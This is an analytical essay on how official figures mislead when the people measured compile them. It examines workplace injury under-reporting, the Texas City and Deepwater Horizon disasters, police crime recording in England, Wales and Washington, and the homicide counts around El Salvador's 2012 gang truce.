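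The official survey, run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), relies on employers' records. Researchers who compared it with other sources found much larger gaps. Brown cites a team at Michigan State University that estimated 869,034 work injuries and illnesses a year in Michigan from 1999 to 2001. The BLS estimate was 281,567, so the survey missed about two thirds. The team attributed three quarters of the missing cases to under-reporting by employers. The survey also excludes some groups by design, including the self-employed and, at the time, government workers. A study from the University of California at Davis estimated the national total at 11 to 12 million nonfatal injuries a year, compared with the official 5.7 million.

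Workers' compensation claims provide a partly independent measure of injuries because they come through insurers. *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments* cites a study that matched individual lost-time injuries in six states. The Bureau of Labor Statistics data missed almost 340,000 of them, the compensation systems missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 appeared in neither.

Researchers can use a method called *capture–recapture* to estimate how many injuries are missing from both of two sources. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applied it to an official register and an insurer's register. The insurer's register listed 44,075 injuries, and 31,189 of these, or 71%, were also in the official register. If the two registers pick up injuries independently, the official register's 70,063 injuries should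 be about 71% of the true total, making that total about 99,000. The registers together list 82,949 different injuries, so about 16,000 would be missing from both. After adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth, the researchers estimated that 13,522 were missing.

The true number is probably higher, because the registers are unlikely to be independent. A temporary worker who fears losing their job has reason to avoid being recorded in either. The study estimated that under-reporting was 50% higher among workers in precarious jobs than among those in standard jobs.

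Under-reporting can explain a falling injury rate only if the share of injuries that go unrecorded has grown. OSHA claimed a 19% reduction in injury rates between 2001 and 2005. If employers recorded 32% of injuries at the start, as in Michigan, a drop to 26% would account for the whole reduction. None of these studies tracked the share recorded over those years, so they don't show how much of the fall was real.

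Some events go unrecorded even where nobody is hiding them. Van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004), in *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, studied a Dutch chemical plant with 200 employees and a near-miss reporting system that had run for about seven years. Staff could report without fear of punishment, and filed about two reports a day. Yet the researchers reread 50 of the reports and found hardly any that described workers correcting their own mistakes.

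Twenty-one of the 24 operators on one of the plant's five shifts kept confidential diaries for 15 working days. They described 33 errors of their own that they had caught in time, and said they would have reported only three of them to the plant's system. With so few cases, the true share of such errors that would be reported could be anywhere from 3% to 24%, but it is clearly small. The operators judged that the errors could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents normally reported.

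The reasons operators gave for not reporting were that the problem was already well known, that the system was not meant for such events, that they had fixed the mistake themselves, or that it had done no harm. None mentioned fear or shame, which managers and safety staff had expected to be a major reason. Legal protection like that given to American pilots would not change this, because the operators were willing to report but saw no point in it. As a result, the plant's near-miss count left out most of the occasions when one person's alertness had prevented an accident.

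### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Even a complete and precise injury rate may give no warning of an explosion. Managers at the Texas City refinery judged its safety largely by its injury rate. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's official investigation, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), reports that on 23 March 2005 operators restarting a unit after a partial shutdown overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through the relief valves and out of a vent stack, then formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Managers had known before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody had repaired them.

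When BP's global head of refining visited the site in July 2004, its managers showed him a "best ever" recordable injury rate. In March of that year, a pipe that inspectors had wanted to examine had burst and started a fire that caused $30 million of damage. In May, a contractor had fallen to his death inside a tower. In September, escaping hot water and steam killed two more workers. These deaths hardly affect a recordable injury rate. At a site with 2,000 full-time workers, three deaths in a year add 0.15 to the rate, the same as three sprained ankles that keep people off work.

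Other figures from the refinery pointed the opposite way:

| | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 607 |
| Process-safety actions completed (target 90%) | 95% | 79% |

The leak counts are too large for chance to explain a 52% rise. Better reporting might explain it, but the refinery's equipment was also out of service more often. By 2004 the refinery ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available. The process safety manager noted that fewer actions were completed on time after the refinery dropped them from its bonus formula in 2003. The site's safety goals included the injury rate but at first left out these actions.

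People at the refinery knew it was dangerous. In August 2004 the process safety manager warned plant managers that major accidents were easy to ignore because they were rare. In November the leadership showed supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work" and photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974. The explosion four months later killed nearly two thirds as many people as the previous 30 years of accidents. Even after these warnings, the proposed remedies were mostly about making workers follow rules.

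BP also set up an outside panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had greatly improved *personal safety*, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person. BP had taken its better injury rates as evidence of acceptable *process safety*, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions, which gave it "a false sense of confidence".

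Boots, handrails and careful driving prevent most personal injuries, while process safety depends on inspecting pipes, repairing instruments and testing alarms. A refinery that postpones repairs to save money can become more likely to explode while its injury rate keeps falling, because a corroded pipe hurts nobody until it bursts. The "best ever" rate may also have been low partly because some injuries went unrecorded. BP's investigation of the March 2004 fire had warned that incentives at the refinery might encourage people to hide mistakes.

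The regulator, OSHA, also relied on injury rates. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the board's lead investigator, Don Holmstrom, criticised OSHA for focusing inspections on sites with high injury rates. OSHA had done only one planned process-safety inspection at the Texas City refinery, in 1998, although fatal accidents had occurred there since 1985.

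On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, and the explosion killed 11 people. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. That record was too long to be luck alone. About 126 people working 12-hour shifts would work nearly 4 million hours in seven years. If the record was complete, the rule of three puts the rate of lost-time injuries below about 0.16 per 200,000 hours.

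Hours before the blowout, the crew and BP's supervisors tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. The pressure readings showed that it was not, but the crew and supervisors accepted a harmless explanation and carried on. Years without a lost-time injury do not show that a crew can interpret such a test correctly.

### Heinrich's triangle

The practice of treating minor injuries as a warning of disasters goes back to a 1931 book by the American insurance man Herbert Heinrich. He claimed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injure nobody. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Minor and major accidents supposedly have the same causes, so preventing minor ones should prevent a proportionate number of major ones.

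The original data are no longer available, so nobody can check them. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives a total of 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused major injuries and 48,334 caused minor ones. These figures were probably calculated by dividing 550,000 in the ratio 1:29:300, which gives the same numbers, rather than taken from the original data. The paper also takes the triangle literally, inferring from a single foundry explosion that 29 minor and 300 harmless accidents had occurred, though nobody had observed them.

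*New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* (Krause, 2010) separates two claims in the triangle. The first, that severe injuries are rarer than mild ones, is true almost everywhere, although the ratio varies. In the American railway data from *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, for example, employees had about six times as many recorded injuries per death as contractors. The second claim, that reducing minor injuries reduces serious ones in proportion, does not follow from the first.

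Suppose a site has 300 injuries a year. Slips and cuts account for 280, and one in 10,000 of those injuries is fatal. Moving machinery and falls from height account for the other 20, and one in 20 of those is fatal. The site can expect about 1.03 deaths a year, nearly all from machinery and falls from height.

| | Injuries | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 1.03 |
| After halving slips and cuts | 160 (−47%) | 1.01 (−1%) |
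| After halving falls and machinery injuries | 290 (−3%) | 0.53 (−49%) |

A campaign against slips and cuts would sharply lower the TRIR but prevent almost no deaths. The TRIR would barely change after a campaign against falls and machinery injuries, even though that campaign would halve the deaths. The triangle can still hold within one type of hazard. Fewer falls from scaffolding should mean fewer deaths from them, if each fall remains as likely to be fatal.

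The evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Cooper cites an Australian study of mining in which lost-time injuries declined but deaths persisted, and an oil industry committee that found injury rates of little use for predicting major accidents. But *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* cites statistical work by Marshall and colleagues that supports the triangle for accidents at work. Cooper gives most weight to two American government studies of mining, one covering more than 25,000 workplaces. He regards them as strong evidence that past injury rates can predict later deaths.

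Cooper defends the rates only as possible predictors. He thinks "the 'jury' is out" on their predictive value and calls for more research. He considers them too open to under-reporting and misclassification to be used for awarding bonuses or assigning blame.

The mining studies and the construction data may both be right, because they concern different comparisons. Suppose 10,000 mines with low injury rates each have one death a century on average, and 10,000 with high injury rates each have two. In a typical year the first group has about 100 deaths and the second about 200, a difference that is easy to detect. A regulator could therefore sensibly use injury rates to decide which mines to inspect first. But the manager of a mine in the second group may well finish a career without a death there, and he can't tell from last month's injuries whether one is coming. High injury rates may also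 go with deaths only because some mines do more dangerous work, in which case cutting minor injuries at those mines would not make deaths less likely.

Cooper suggests that companies also count serious injuries and events that could have caused one. Serious injuries alone are too rare to give a reliable rate. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) points out that death rates vary by chance even more than the TRIR. Including potential injuries gives larger numbers, but someone has to judge which events could have caused a serious injury.

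Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose measuring safeguards instead. An observer visits a work crew and lists every hazard with more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly the energy of a person falling two metres. Contact with a hazard above this level is most likely to cause serious injury or death. The observer then checks whether each hazard has a *direct control*, a safeguard that works even if the worker makes a mistake, such as a machine guard. Training and warning signs don't qualify. In their example, a crew installing a shelter over a pipe faces nine such hazards and has direct controls for five, a score of 56%.

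This method measures the capacity for harm, so it can reveal a danger before anybody gets hurt. It also produces data on every visit, whereas a small crew may go years without a recordable injury. But one visit is a small sample. If the nine hazards are typical of the crew's work, the crew's usual score could be anywhere from about 27% to 81%. In March 2026, Erkal was still presenting the method as an alternative in *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast from the American Society of Safety Professionals. A company that ties bonuses to the score will need observers who don't receive those bonuses, because an observer can raise the score by leaving an uncontrolled hazard off the list.

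## Police crime figures in England and Wales and in Washington, D.C.

Police forces, like employers who log workplace injuries, compile the figures by which other people judge them, so Campbell's law applies to both. Before a crime appears in the figures, somebody, usually the victim, has to report it. An officer then decides whether to record it as a crime and chooses an offence, such as burglary or assault. A supervisor checks that choice, and a later review may change the offence to a lesser one or cancel the record.

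Police in England and Wales must record a crime if, on the balance of probabilities, one took place. They may cancel the record (a *no-crime*) only if further verifiable information shows that no crime happened. Each force has a crime registrar, who audits the records and makes the final decision in disputes. These rules have been in place since 2002, but for years hardly anyone checked whether officers followed them.

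### The 2014 audit in England and Wales

In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, withdrew its National Statistics quality mark from police-recorded crime. It cited "accumulating evidence" that the underlying data might be unreliable, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police crime figures can't be trusted*. Police Professional's *UKSA Downgrades Police Crime Statistics* reports that the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes the figures, also knew too little about the data to warn users of their limits. The Authority's chair, Sir Andrew Dilnot, told Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee of long-standing concern that regular audits had lapsed since 2007–08. Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014) reports that serving and former officers had told MPs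 two months before the decision that some forces routinely manipulated their figures.

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) then inspected all 43 police forces. Its auditors checked over 8,000 reports of crime made to the police between November 2012 and October 2013 to see whether officers had recorded them. HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014) reports that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The unrecorded share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offences. With a simple random sample of that size, chance would move the overall figure by only about one percentage point. The samples from individual forces were too small to compare one force with another.

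The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 that concerned rapes. The police cancelled only 3.1% of recorded crimes, so if a fifth of all cancellations were wrong, as in the sample, wrongful cancellations removed about 0.6% of recorded crime. The police had also classified the offence correctly in 96% of the records. Most of the missing crimes were therefore ones that an officer heard about and never recorded. The audit did not establish how many crimes officers had left out on purpose.

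### Asking the victims

The Crime Survey for England and Wales does not use police records. Interviewers ask people in thousands of households which crimes they have suffered in the past year, whether or not they told anyone, and statisticians scale up the answers to the whole population. A chief constable who wants a lower figure cannot influence the answers, so the survey is an independent measure.

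In the year to September 2013, the survey's estimate was less than half its 1995 peak and the lowest since the survey began in 1981, according to ACPO (2014), the association of chief police officers. The faults that HMIC found cannot have produced this fall, because the survey does not use police records. They would also have been too small to explain it, because even if the police had recorded every reported crime in 1995, a drop to recording 81% of them would have cut the police count by only 19%.

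The survey also has gaps. It leaves out homicides, because the victims cannot answer, and crimes against businesses. People may also hide sexual offences from an interviewer. Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?* notes that the survey still finds ten times as many sexual offences as police records contain. If the police record 74% of those that victims report, then victims report only about one in seven. This estimate is rough because the two sources define the offences differently. Most sexual offences are therefore missing from police figures because nobody told the police. If victims began to report one in five, the police count would rise by nearly half even if the number of offences stayed the same.

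Comparing the two series can show when police recording changes. For crimes that both cover, the police count divided by the survey estimate is roughly the share of crimes that victims report and police record. If that ratio falls while victims are as willing to report as before, the police are probably recording less. The series had been diverging for about a decade before 2014, which was one reason to suspect under-recording, but the ratio then rose. In the year to September 2013, the survey estimate fell by 10% and the police count by only 3%. In the year to March 2014, the survey estimate fell by 14%, to 7.3 million incidents, while the police count stayed at 3.7 million, according to the ONS figures in Your Expert Witness' *Crime survey shows another fall, while reported crime remains steady*. Better recording under scrutiny probably explains part of the change, although the two series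 do not cover exactly the same crimes.

After the audit, the police count rose while the survey kept falling. Ashmore reported in *Police recorded crime rises 13%* that the police count rose by 13% in the year to June 2017. The ONS attributed some of the rise to better recording, but its statistician John Flatley said that some crime had really increased. The police recorded 6.6 million crimes in the year to June 2025, up from 4.2 million in 2014/15. The ONS described this rise as "largely influenced by improvements in recording standards", in a statement quoted by the broadcaster LBC.

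HMIC's audit found that police recorded 81% of reported crimes. Recording all of them would raise the count by 23%. The count actually rose by 57%, so complete recording of the kinds of crime that HMIC audited could explain less than half of the rise. The rest must have other causes, such as victims reporting more, changes to the counting rules, or more crime of some types. HMIC also warned that its auditors had concentrated on places where they expected to find crimes, and that police logs of anti-social behaviour might contain other crimes.

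The police figures have not regained their old status. The Authority set 16 requirements for restoring it, and in February 2015 the National Statistician reported good progress (Pullinger, 2015, *Police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*). But ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (July 2026) still labels police-recorded crime "official statistics", while the survey has the higher label of "accredited official statistics", the present name for National Statistics. The survey's weakness is its response rate of 48%, far below earlier levels, although ONS says a review found little effect on reliability. ONS recommends the survey for long-term trends in violence and theft, but prefers police data for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons.

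### The dispute in Washington

On 11 August 2025 President Donald Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, D.C., and said that crime there was getting worse. The city's Metropolitan Police Department figures showed the opposite. The department had recorded 1,026 assaults with a dangerous weapon in 2024, down 27% on 2023, and 534 so far in 2025, compared with 668 in the same period of 2024. Washington Free Beacon (2025), a conservative news site, cited these figures and argued that the true numbers were probably higher. In July the head of the police union, Gregg Pemberton, had accused senior officers of ordering subordinates to record serious crimes as lesser ones. The department had also suspended a commander accused of changing statistics.

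Recording a crime as a lesser offence could lower the published figures because the department's daily crime report counts only nine kinds of felony. These include assault with a dangerous weapon, but not simple assault or endangerment with a firearm, a newer offence that covers recklessly firing a gun without hitting anyone.

The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee interviewed eight current and former district commanders for *Leadership Breakdown*, published in December 2025. "Commander A" said they had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon, and an executive assistant chief sent word back that it was endangerment with a firearm. "Commander B" had found a case in which a resident came home to an open door and a missing television, and officers recorded an unlawful entry and a theft instead of a burglary. This kept the case out of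 the published burglary count. Several commanders said that the police chief, Pamela Smith, humiliated or removed people who brought her bad numbers. The committee concluded that she had given them an incentive to manipulate the figures, but it did not estimate how many crimes were affected.

Five days later House Oversight Democrats published their own account of the same interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), in which several commanders deny any pressure to downgrade offences. Commander D thought that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have counted as unlawful discharge, an even lesser offence, so the new category had not taken them from the assault figures. The committee had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check how fairly either party had chosen its quotations. But both parties quote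 Commander A, who made two compatible statements: that the department's use of the new category was "inappropriate", and that crime was down from 2023 ("I've lived that").

In a separate review, federal prosecutors examined nearly 6,000 police reports and spoke to more than 50 witnesses, Fox News reports. The US Attorney for the city, Jeanine Pirro, said that a significant number of reports had been misclassified, making crime look lower than it was. Neither her office nor the committee found grounds for criminal charges, according to the Associated Press (2025). A leaked draft of the prosecutors' report called the statistics likely inaccurate and cited witnesses who described years of deliberate downgrading before Smith became chief (Fox 5 DC, *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*).

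Smith, who resigned in December 2025, has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. The mayor, Muriel Bowser, credited Smith and her officers with the fall in crime and called the committee's report a rush to judgement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. The department's own internal affairs investigation led to the proposed firing of 13 senior officials, some of them accused of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences. It did not find that Smith had personally ordered a misclassification. These details come from NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, whose reporter had seen the unpublished 554-page document.

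Bowser also asked the D.C. Office of the Inspector General to investigate. Its report, *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), describes how easily a wrong classification could go uncorrected. A sergeant or lieutenant approves each officer's report before it enters the public figures. Until about 2013, a unit outside the patrol command then compared the offence with the officer's description of events and could send the report back. The department closed that unit and did not replace it. Authorised users of the records system could change the offence on an approved report without getting a second approval or notifying the officer who wrote it. The system logged these edits, but nobody routinely read the logs.

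The inspectors did not test whether past figures were accurate, so their findings show that manipulation would have been easy, but not how much took place. The interim police chief, Jeffery Carroll, accepted all five of their recommendations, including a new review unit. The department declined one element, a comparison of emergency calls with crime reports, saying that call handlers are not trained to classify offences. The inspectors asked it to reconsider because the comparison can reveal crimes for which no report was written.

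### Could downgrading explain the fall?

A killing is much harder for police to downgrade than an assault, because there is a body, a medical examiner rules on the cause of death, and relatives and reporters ask questions. Homicide counts are therefore a useful check on other crime figures, although a government can distort them too, as El Salvador's record since 2019 shows.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
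|---|---|---|---|
| Assaults with a dangerous weapon | about 1,405 | 1,026 | −27% |
| Homicides | 274 | 187 | −32% |

Homicides fell slightly more than assaults. If downgrading had produced the fall in assaults, homicides should have stayed level or fallen much less. In 2025 homicides dropped by another third, to 126. Chance is a poor explanation for either year's fall, since the coin-toss test gives p-values below 0.001. Independent sources such as the Gun Violence Archive, which compiles shootings from news and official reports, show much the same trend in killings.

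The FBI counts 116 homicides in the city in 2025 instead of 126. The inspector general's office considers both numbers correct, because the FBI uses different definitions, dates each crime by when it happened and includes reports from other agencies. Switching from one source to the other between years could create a false fall of 8%, far smaller than the real one.

Homicide counts provide little evidence about burglary, and they can mislead about assault because the share of assaults that end in death can change with the weapons people use and the quality of emergency care. House Oversight Democrats also point to emergency-room visits for gunshot wounds and to microphones that detect gunfire, neither of which depends on how an officer classifies an assault. FBI data are only partly independent, since they come mainly from the same police reports. But they cover many offences that the daily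 crime report omits, so an assault that officers moved to an unpublished local category can still appear in the FBI data.

The choice of starting year also affects how large a fall appears. Thomas Abt, a criminologist at the University of Maryland, told Michigan Public (2025) that murder in the city had worsened steadily from 2012 before a "dramatic turnaround" about two years earlier. Because 2023 was an exceptionally bad year, some of the fall afterwards may be regression to the mean rather than the result of policy.

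As with unrecorded injuries, downgrading exaggerates a fall only if the downgraded share has grown. To find out how much growth would explain the fall in assaults, an analyst can assume various shares and recalculate the number of assaults that happened:

| Share downgraded in 2023 | Share downgraded in 2024 | Real change in assaults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −27% |
| 10% | 20% | −18% |
| 10% | 34% | 0% |

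In the middle row, the department doubles its downgrading and the published fall is 1.5 times the real one, but assaults still become less common. For downgrading to explain the whole published fall, the department would have had to downgrade about 535 assaults in 2024, compared with 156 the year before. That is 379 more, or roughly one extra a day.

The known cases fall well short of this. According to House Oversight Democrats, the prosecutors' draft listed ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assaults with a dangerous weapon, and six cases wrongly classified as endangerment with a firearm. These numbers come from one party's summary of an unpublished draft, and they leave out assaults that officers recorded as simple assault or never recorded. Without knowing how the prosecutors chose their 6,000 reports, nobody can scale the results up to the whole city. A random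 sample of lesser offences, reread by people outside the department, would allow a proper estimate.

Los Angeles police admitted in 2015 that they had recorded about 14,000 assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, which lowered the city's crime rate by 7%, according to the Washington Free Beacon. Misclassification on that scale could account for a fall of a few per cent, but not one of 27%.

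Analysts can also add up the categories between which officers might move a case. If burglaries fall by 200 while unlawful entries rise by 200, the combined total stays level and reclassification probably explains the change. Reclassification between the two doesn't explain a fall in both. This method works best when the categories are of similar size, because a few hundred downgraded assaults would hardly show among thousands of simple assaults. It also misses crimes that officers never recorded, which were the main problem in England and Wales.

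The 2026 figures need the same check, this time for a rise in recorded assaults. By mid-May, killings in Washington were down 36% on the previous year and robberies 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon were up, according to The Washington Times (2026). The department had introduced compulsory training on classification in February and restricted who could edit reports in April. If assaults rose only because officers stopped downgrading them, lesser offences such as endangerment with a firearm should have fallen by a similar number, and emergency-room visits for gunshot wounds should not have increased. If those visits have also increased, more people are probably being shot.

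## The 2012 gang truce in El Salvador

In March 2012 El Salvador's two largest street gangs, Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13) and Barrio 18, agreed to a truce that mediators linked to the government had helped arrange. Homicides fell from 404 in February to 157 in April and stayed near that level for over a year. After the truce collapsed, the country of about 6.5 million people had 6,656 homicides in 2015. These homicide counts come from *Homicidios registrados en el mes de enero 2016* (2016), by the state forensic institute, the Instituto de Medicina Legal.

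Homicide counts were a useful check on Washington's assault figures, but in El Salvador they needed checking themselves, because gangs can bury victims where nobody will find them.

### What each side gave

Two men talked to the imprisoned gang leaders: Raúl Mijango, a former guerrilla commander who had advised Security Minister David Munguía Payés, and Fabio Colindres, the head chaplain of the army and police. The gangs promised to stop the killings, the forced recruitment of young people and violence near schools, according to *One Year into the Gang Truce in El Salvador* (Thale, Bateman and Goerdt, 2013), a commentary from the advocacy group Washington Office on Latin America. The leaders asked for better prison conditions, an end to intimate searches of visiting relatives, and jobs for their members. They refused to give up extortion, saying the gangs had no other income.

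The authorities moved some gang leaders to lower-security prisons and relaxed the searches. Katz, Hedberg and Amaya (2016), in *Gang truce for violence prevention, El Salvador*, add that the prisoners received special visits and were allowed to communicate with people outside, so that they could settle disputes before anyone was killed. These concessions also gave the leaders the means to enforce the truce.

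The government first denied that a truce existed, then said it had only let the mediators into the prisons. Later Munguía Payés claimed the idea as his own. Outsiders therefore had reason to wonder whether they knew all the terms. Some accounts include direct payments to gang leaders, according to El Salvador Now's *Did El Salvador's Gang Truce Lead to More Violence* (2025).

| Period | Homicides per month |
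|---|---|
| January 2010 – February 2012 | 354 |
| March 2012 | 255 |
| April 2012 – June 2013 | 172 |
| July 2013 – February 2014 | 243 |
| March 2014 – February 2015 | 340 |
| March – December 2015 | 601 |

The averages combine the institute's monthly counts with its totals for 2010 and 2011, which appear in Fundaungo's *Evolución de los homicidios en El Salvador, 2009-2015* (2015). Chance cannot explain a fall from 404 to 157, since a monthly count of about 400 has a standard deviation of only 20. Exposure cannot explain it either, because the population barely changed. (The institute's own rate for 2015, 115.8 per 100,000 people, is too high because it uses the 2007 census. With Fundaungo's population figure for 2015, it is about 103.)

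### How many deaths the truce prevented

Katz, Hedberg and Amaya compared homicide rates in all 262 of the country's municipalities during the 26 months before the truce and the first 22 months after it began. Their model controlled for the earlier trend, the time of year, recent killings in the same place and killings nearby. It gave a rate ratio of 0.61, meaning the homicide rate was 39% lower than it would otherwise have been. With further controls, such as income, unemployment and the number of gang members, the ratio was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.63).

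Killings fell from about 354 a month to 218, according to the paper. A drop of 136 a month over 22 months comes to about 3,000 fewer deaths, but the researchers estimate that the truce prevented about 5,500. Their number is larger because they used a different *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the truce. Killings had been rising before March 2012, and they assumed the rise would have continued.

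The figure of 218 also seems to be an average over the 28 months to June 2014, when killings were already climbing. The forensic institute's counts give 195 a month for the 22 months, and the paper's own averages per municipality give 194. With 195, the results for four counterfactuals are:

| Assumed homicides per month without a truce | Deaths prevented in 22 months |
|---|---|
| 334, the average for 2010 | 3,050 |
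| 354, the average for the 26 months before | 3,500 |
| 409, the average for January and February 2012 | 4,700 |
| 445, the average implied by 5,500 deaths prevented | 5,500 |

If the 5,500 also covers 28 months, the implied average is about 415, and the second row's method gives 3,800 deaths prevented. Either way, the paper's estimate holds only if the earlier rise would have continued for about two more years. January and February 2012 are also a poor baseline, because killings might have fallen anyway after two unusually bad months. An estimate of about 3,500 is safer because it assumes only that killings would have stayed at their recent average.

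The truce reduced homicides most in municipalities with many imprisoned MS-13 members. The homicide rate fell by nearly 40% in municipalities with 10 such members per 100,000 residents, and by about 70% in those with 400. Katz and colleagues infer that MS-13's imprisoned leaders had strong control over members on the street. They found no such pattern for Barrio 18, and suggest that a conflict between its two factions had weakened its leaders.

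### Hidden bodies

The police and the forensic institute count homicides separately, and Katz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 between the two series. This makes it unlikely that the police were doctoring their figures. But a victim whose body is never found is likely to be missing from both counts.

Gangs had reasons to hide bodies. "If there is no body, there's no evidence," a former policeman told The Independent, which reports that police officers also concealed killings of suspects. During the truce, hiding a murder also avoided embarrassing leaders who had promised fewer deaths. The journalist Katie Jones (2021), in *Looking hard at disappearances in El Salvador*, suggests that a local gang boss might kill a rival secretly to avoid angering the leaders in prison.

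Katz and colleagues also looked for displacement to other crimes. After adjusting for trends, they found no significant change in extortion, robbery, rape, theft or vehicle crime. Police-recorded disappearances rose slightly, from an average of 3.01 to 3.31 per municipality a year, or from about 790 to 870 nationwide. This rise was not statistically significant, and after adjusting for trends they found a significant decrease instead.

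A second study from 2016, also based on police data, reports a much larger rise. The table shows the study's rates as approximate numbers of people, calculated from Fundaungo's population figures.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearances per 100,000 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 26.1 | 30.7 | 37.4 |
| Disappearances | 370 | 990 | 1,640 | 1,950 | 2,390 |
| Homicides | 4,004 | 4,371 | 2,594 | 2,513 | 3,921 |

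The two studies differ partly because they use different data. The second reports about 1,800 disappearances a year for 2012 and 2013, twice as many as Katz and colleagues report for the truce, so the two teams cannot have used the same records.

The trend adjustment also changes the result. Disappearances rose by about 610 between 2010 and 2011, before the truce. If they had kept rising by that amount each year, there would have been about 3,810 in 2012 and 2013 together. The second study's rates imply about 3,590, so even its steep rise is a small decrease relative to that trend. But two yearly figures are a very weak basis for a trend, since one change in how police recorded missing people could have produced the whole increase from 2010 to 2011. The decrease that Katz and colleagues report deserves little weight for the same reason.

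The second study examined whether homicides and disappearances happen in the same places. It did not try to estimate how many bodies the gangs hid. Its model treats the number of each crime in a municipality as a Poisson count and assumes that neighbouring municipalities resemble each other. It divides the risk of disappearance into two unmeasured parts, one that also affects homicide and one that does not. The researchers interpret the shared part as gang activity, although it would also include anything else that affects both crimes.

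They fitted the model separately to the years before, during and after the truce. The shared part explained 79% of the variation in disappearance risk between municipalities in 2010–2011, 46% in 2012–2013 and 66% in 2014. The researchers concluded that gangs had not started making people disappear to protect the truce, because disappearances already clustered in violent areas before it and still did afterwards. That is reasonable, but gangs could still have used an old practice more often once open killing had worse consequences for them. The drop from 79% to 46% would fit such a change, since a place where gangs hid more victims would have fewer recorded homicides and more disappearances.

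The national totals give a rough upper limit on how much of the fall in homicides could be due to killers hiding bodies. Compared with two years at the 2011 level, 2012 and 2013 together had about 3,640 fewer homicides and 1,620 more disappearances. Even if every additional missing person had been murdered, those deaths would offset only about 45% of the fall. Using the average of 2010 and 2011 as the baseline raises the share to about two thirds, but it also counts part of an earlier rise as an effect of the truce.

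These limits assume that police heard about the additional disappearances. Some families don't report them for fear of reprisals. If fewer than half of the additional cases reached the police, hidden murders could account for the entire fall in homicides from 2011. In early 2014 the forensic institute said that disappearances had risen by almost as much as homicides had fallen. Reports can also overstate the rise in disappearances if publicity makes families more willing to come forward. El Faro's *If They Don't Behave, They Disappear* describes how the disappearance of a teenager, Alison Renderos, started a national debate and showed that public pressure could speed up an investigation.

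Monthly figures are better evidence about the start of the truce. The Christian Science Monitor's *El Salvador sees drop in murders but rise in disappearances* (May 2012) reported that 692 people had gone missing in San Salvador in the first four months of the year, up from 636 a year earlier. But the monthly counts from January to April were 197, 212, 136 and 147, so they fell after the truce began. If gangs had simply started hiding their victims, the counts should have jumped in March and April.

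Disappearances also kept rising in 2014, when the truce was breaking down and open killings were increasing again. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that gangs hid bodies mainly to keep the homicide count low.

Hidden graves provide some physical evidence of concealed killings. Prosecutors found 158 of them from 2014 to 2016, compared with 80 in the previous eight years, according to a report by the Salvadoran legal foundation FESPAD that Jones describes. The report calls 2013 an "inflection point". However, the date a grave was found doesn't show when the victim was killed, and prosecutors may have searched harder in the later period. The evidence as a whole suggests that gangs hid some killings during the truce, but that most of the fall in recorded killings was probably real.

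### The return of the killings

Homicides rose from 186 in June 2013 to 253 in July, shortly after Munguía Payés and the head of the police were removed. Mijango called the increase a temporary crisis but blamed it partly on their departure, according to LatinNews' *El Salvador* (2013). The government withdrew its concessions step by step until early 2015. In August 2015 there were 918 homicides, or about 30 a day.

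Jones and Lloyd (2025), in *Killing as Capital*, estimated the truce's effect on homicides in three periods:

| Period | Effect on homicides |
|---|---|
| Truce, March 2012 – April 2013 | −1,130 |
| Gradual revocation, May 2013 – January 2015 | −551 |
| After revocation, February 2015 – December 2016 | +2,250 |
| Total | +569 |

By this estimate, the truce and its gradual revocation prevented 1,681 homicides, but the country ended up with 569 more than it would have had without the truce. The method, called *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in homicides in a comparison group from the change over the same period in a group that the truce should have affected. This removes influences common to both groups, assuming that homicides in both would have changed by the same amount without the truce.

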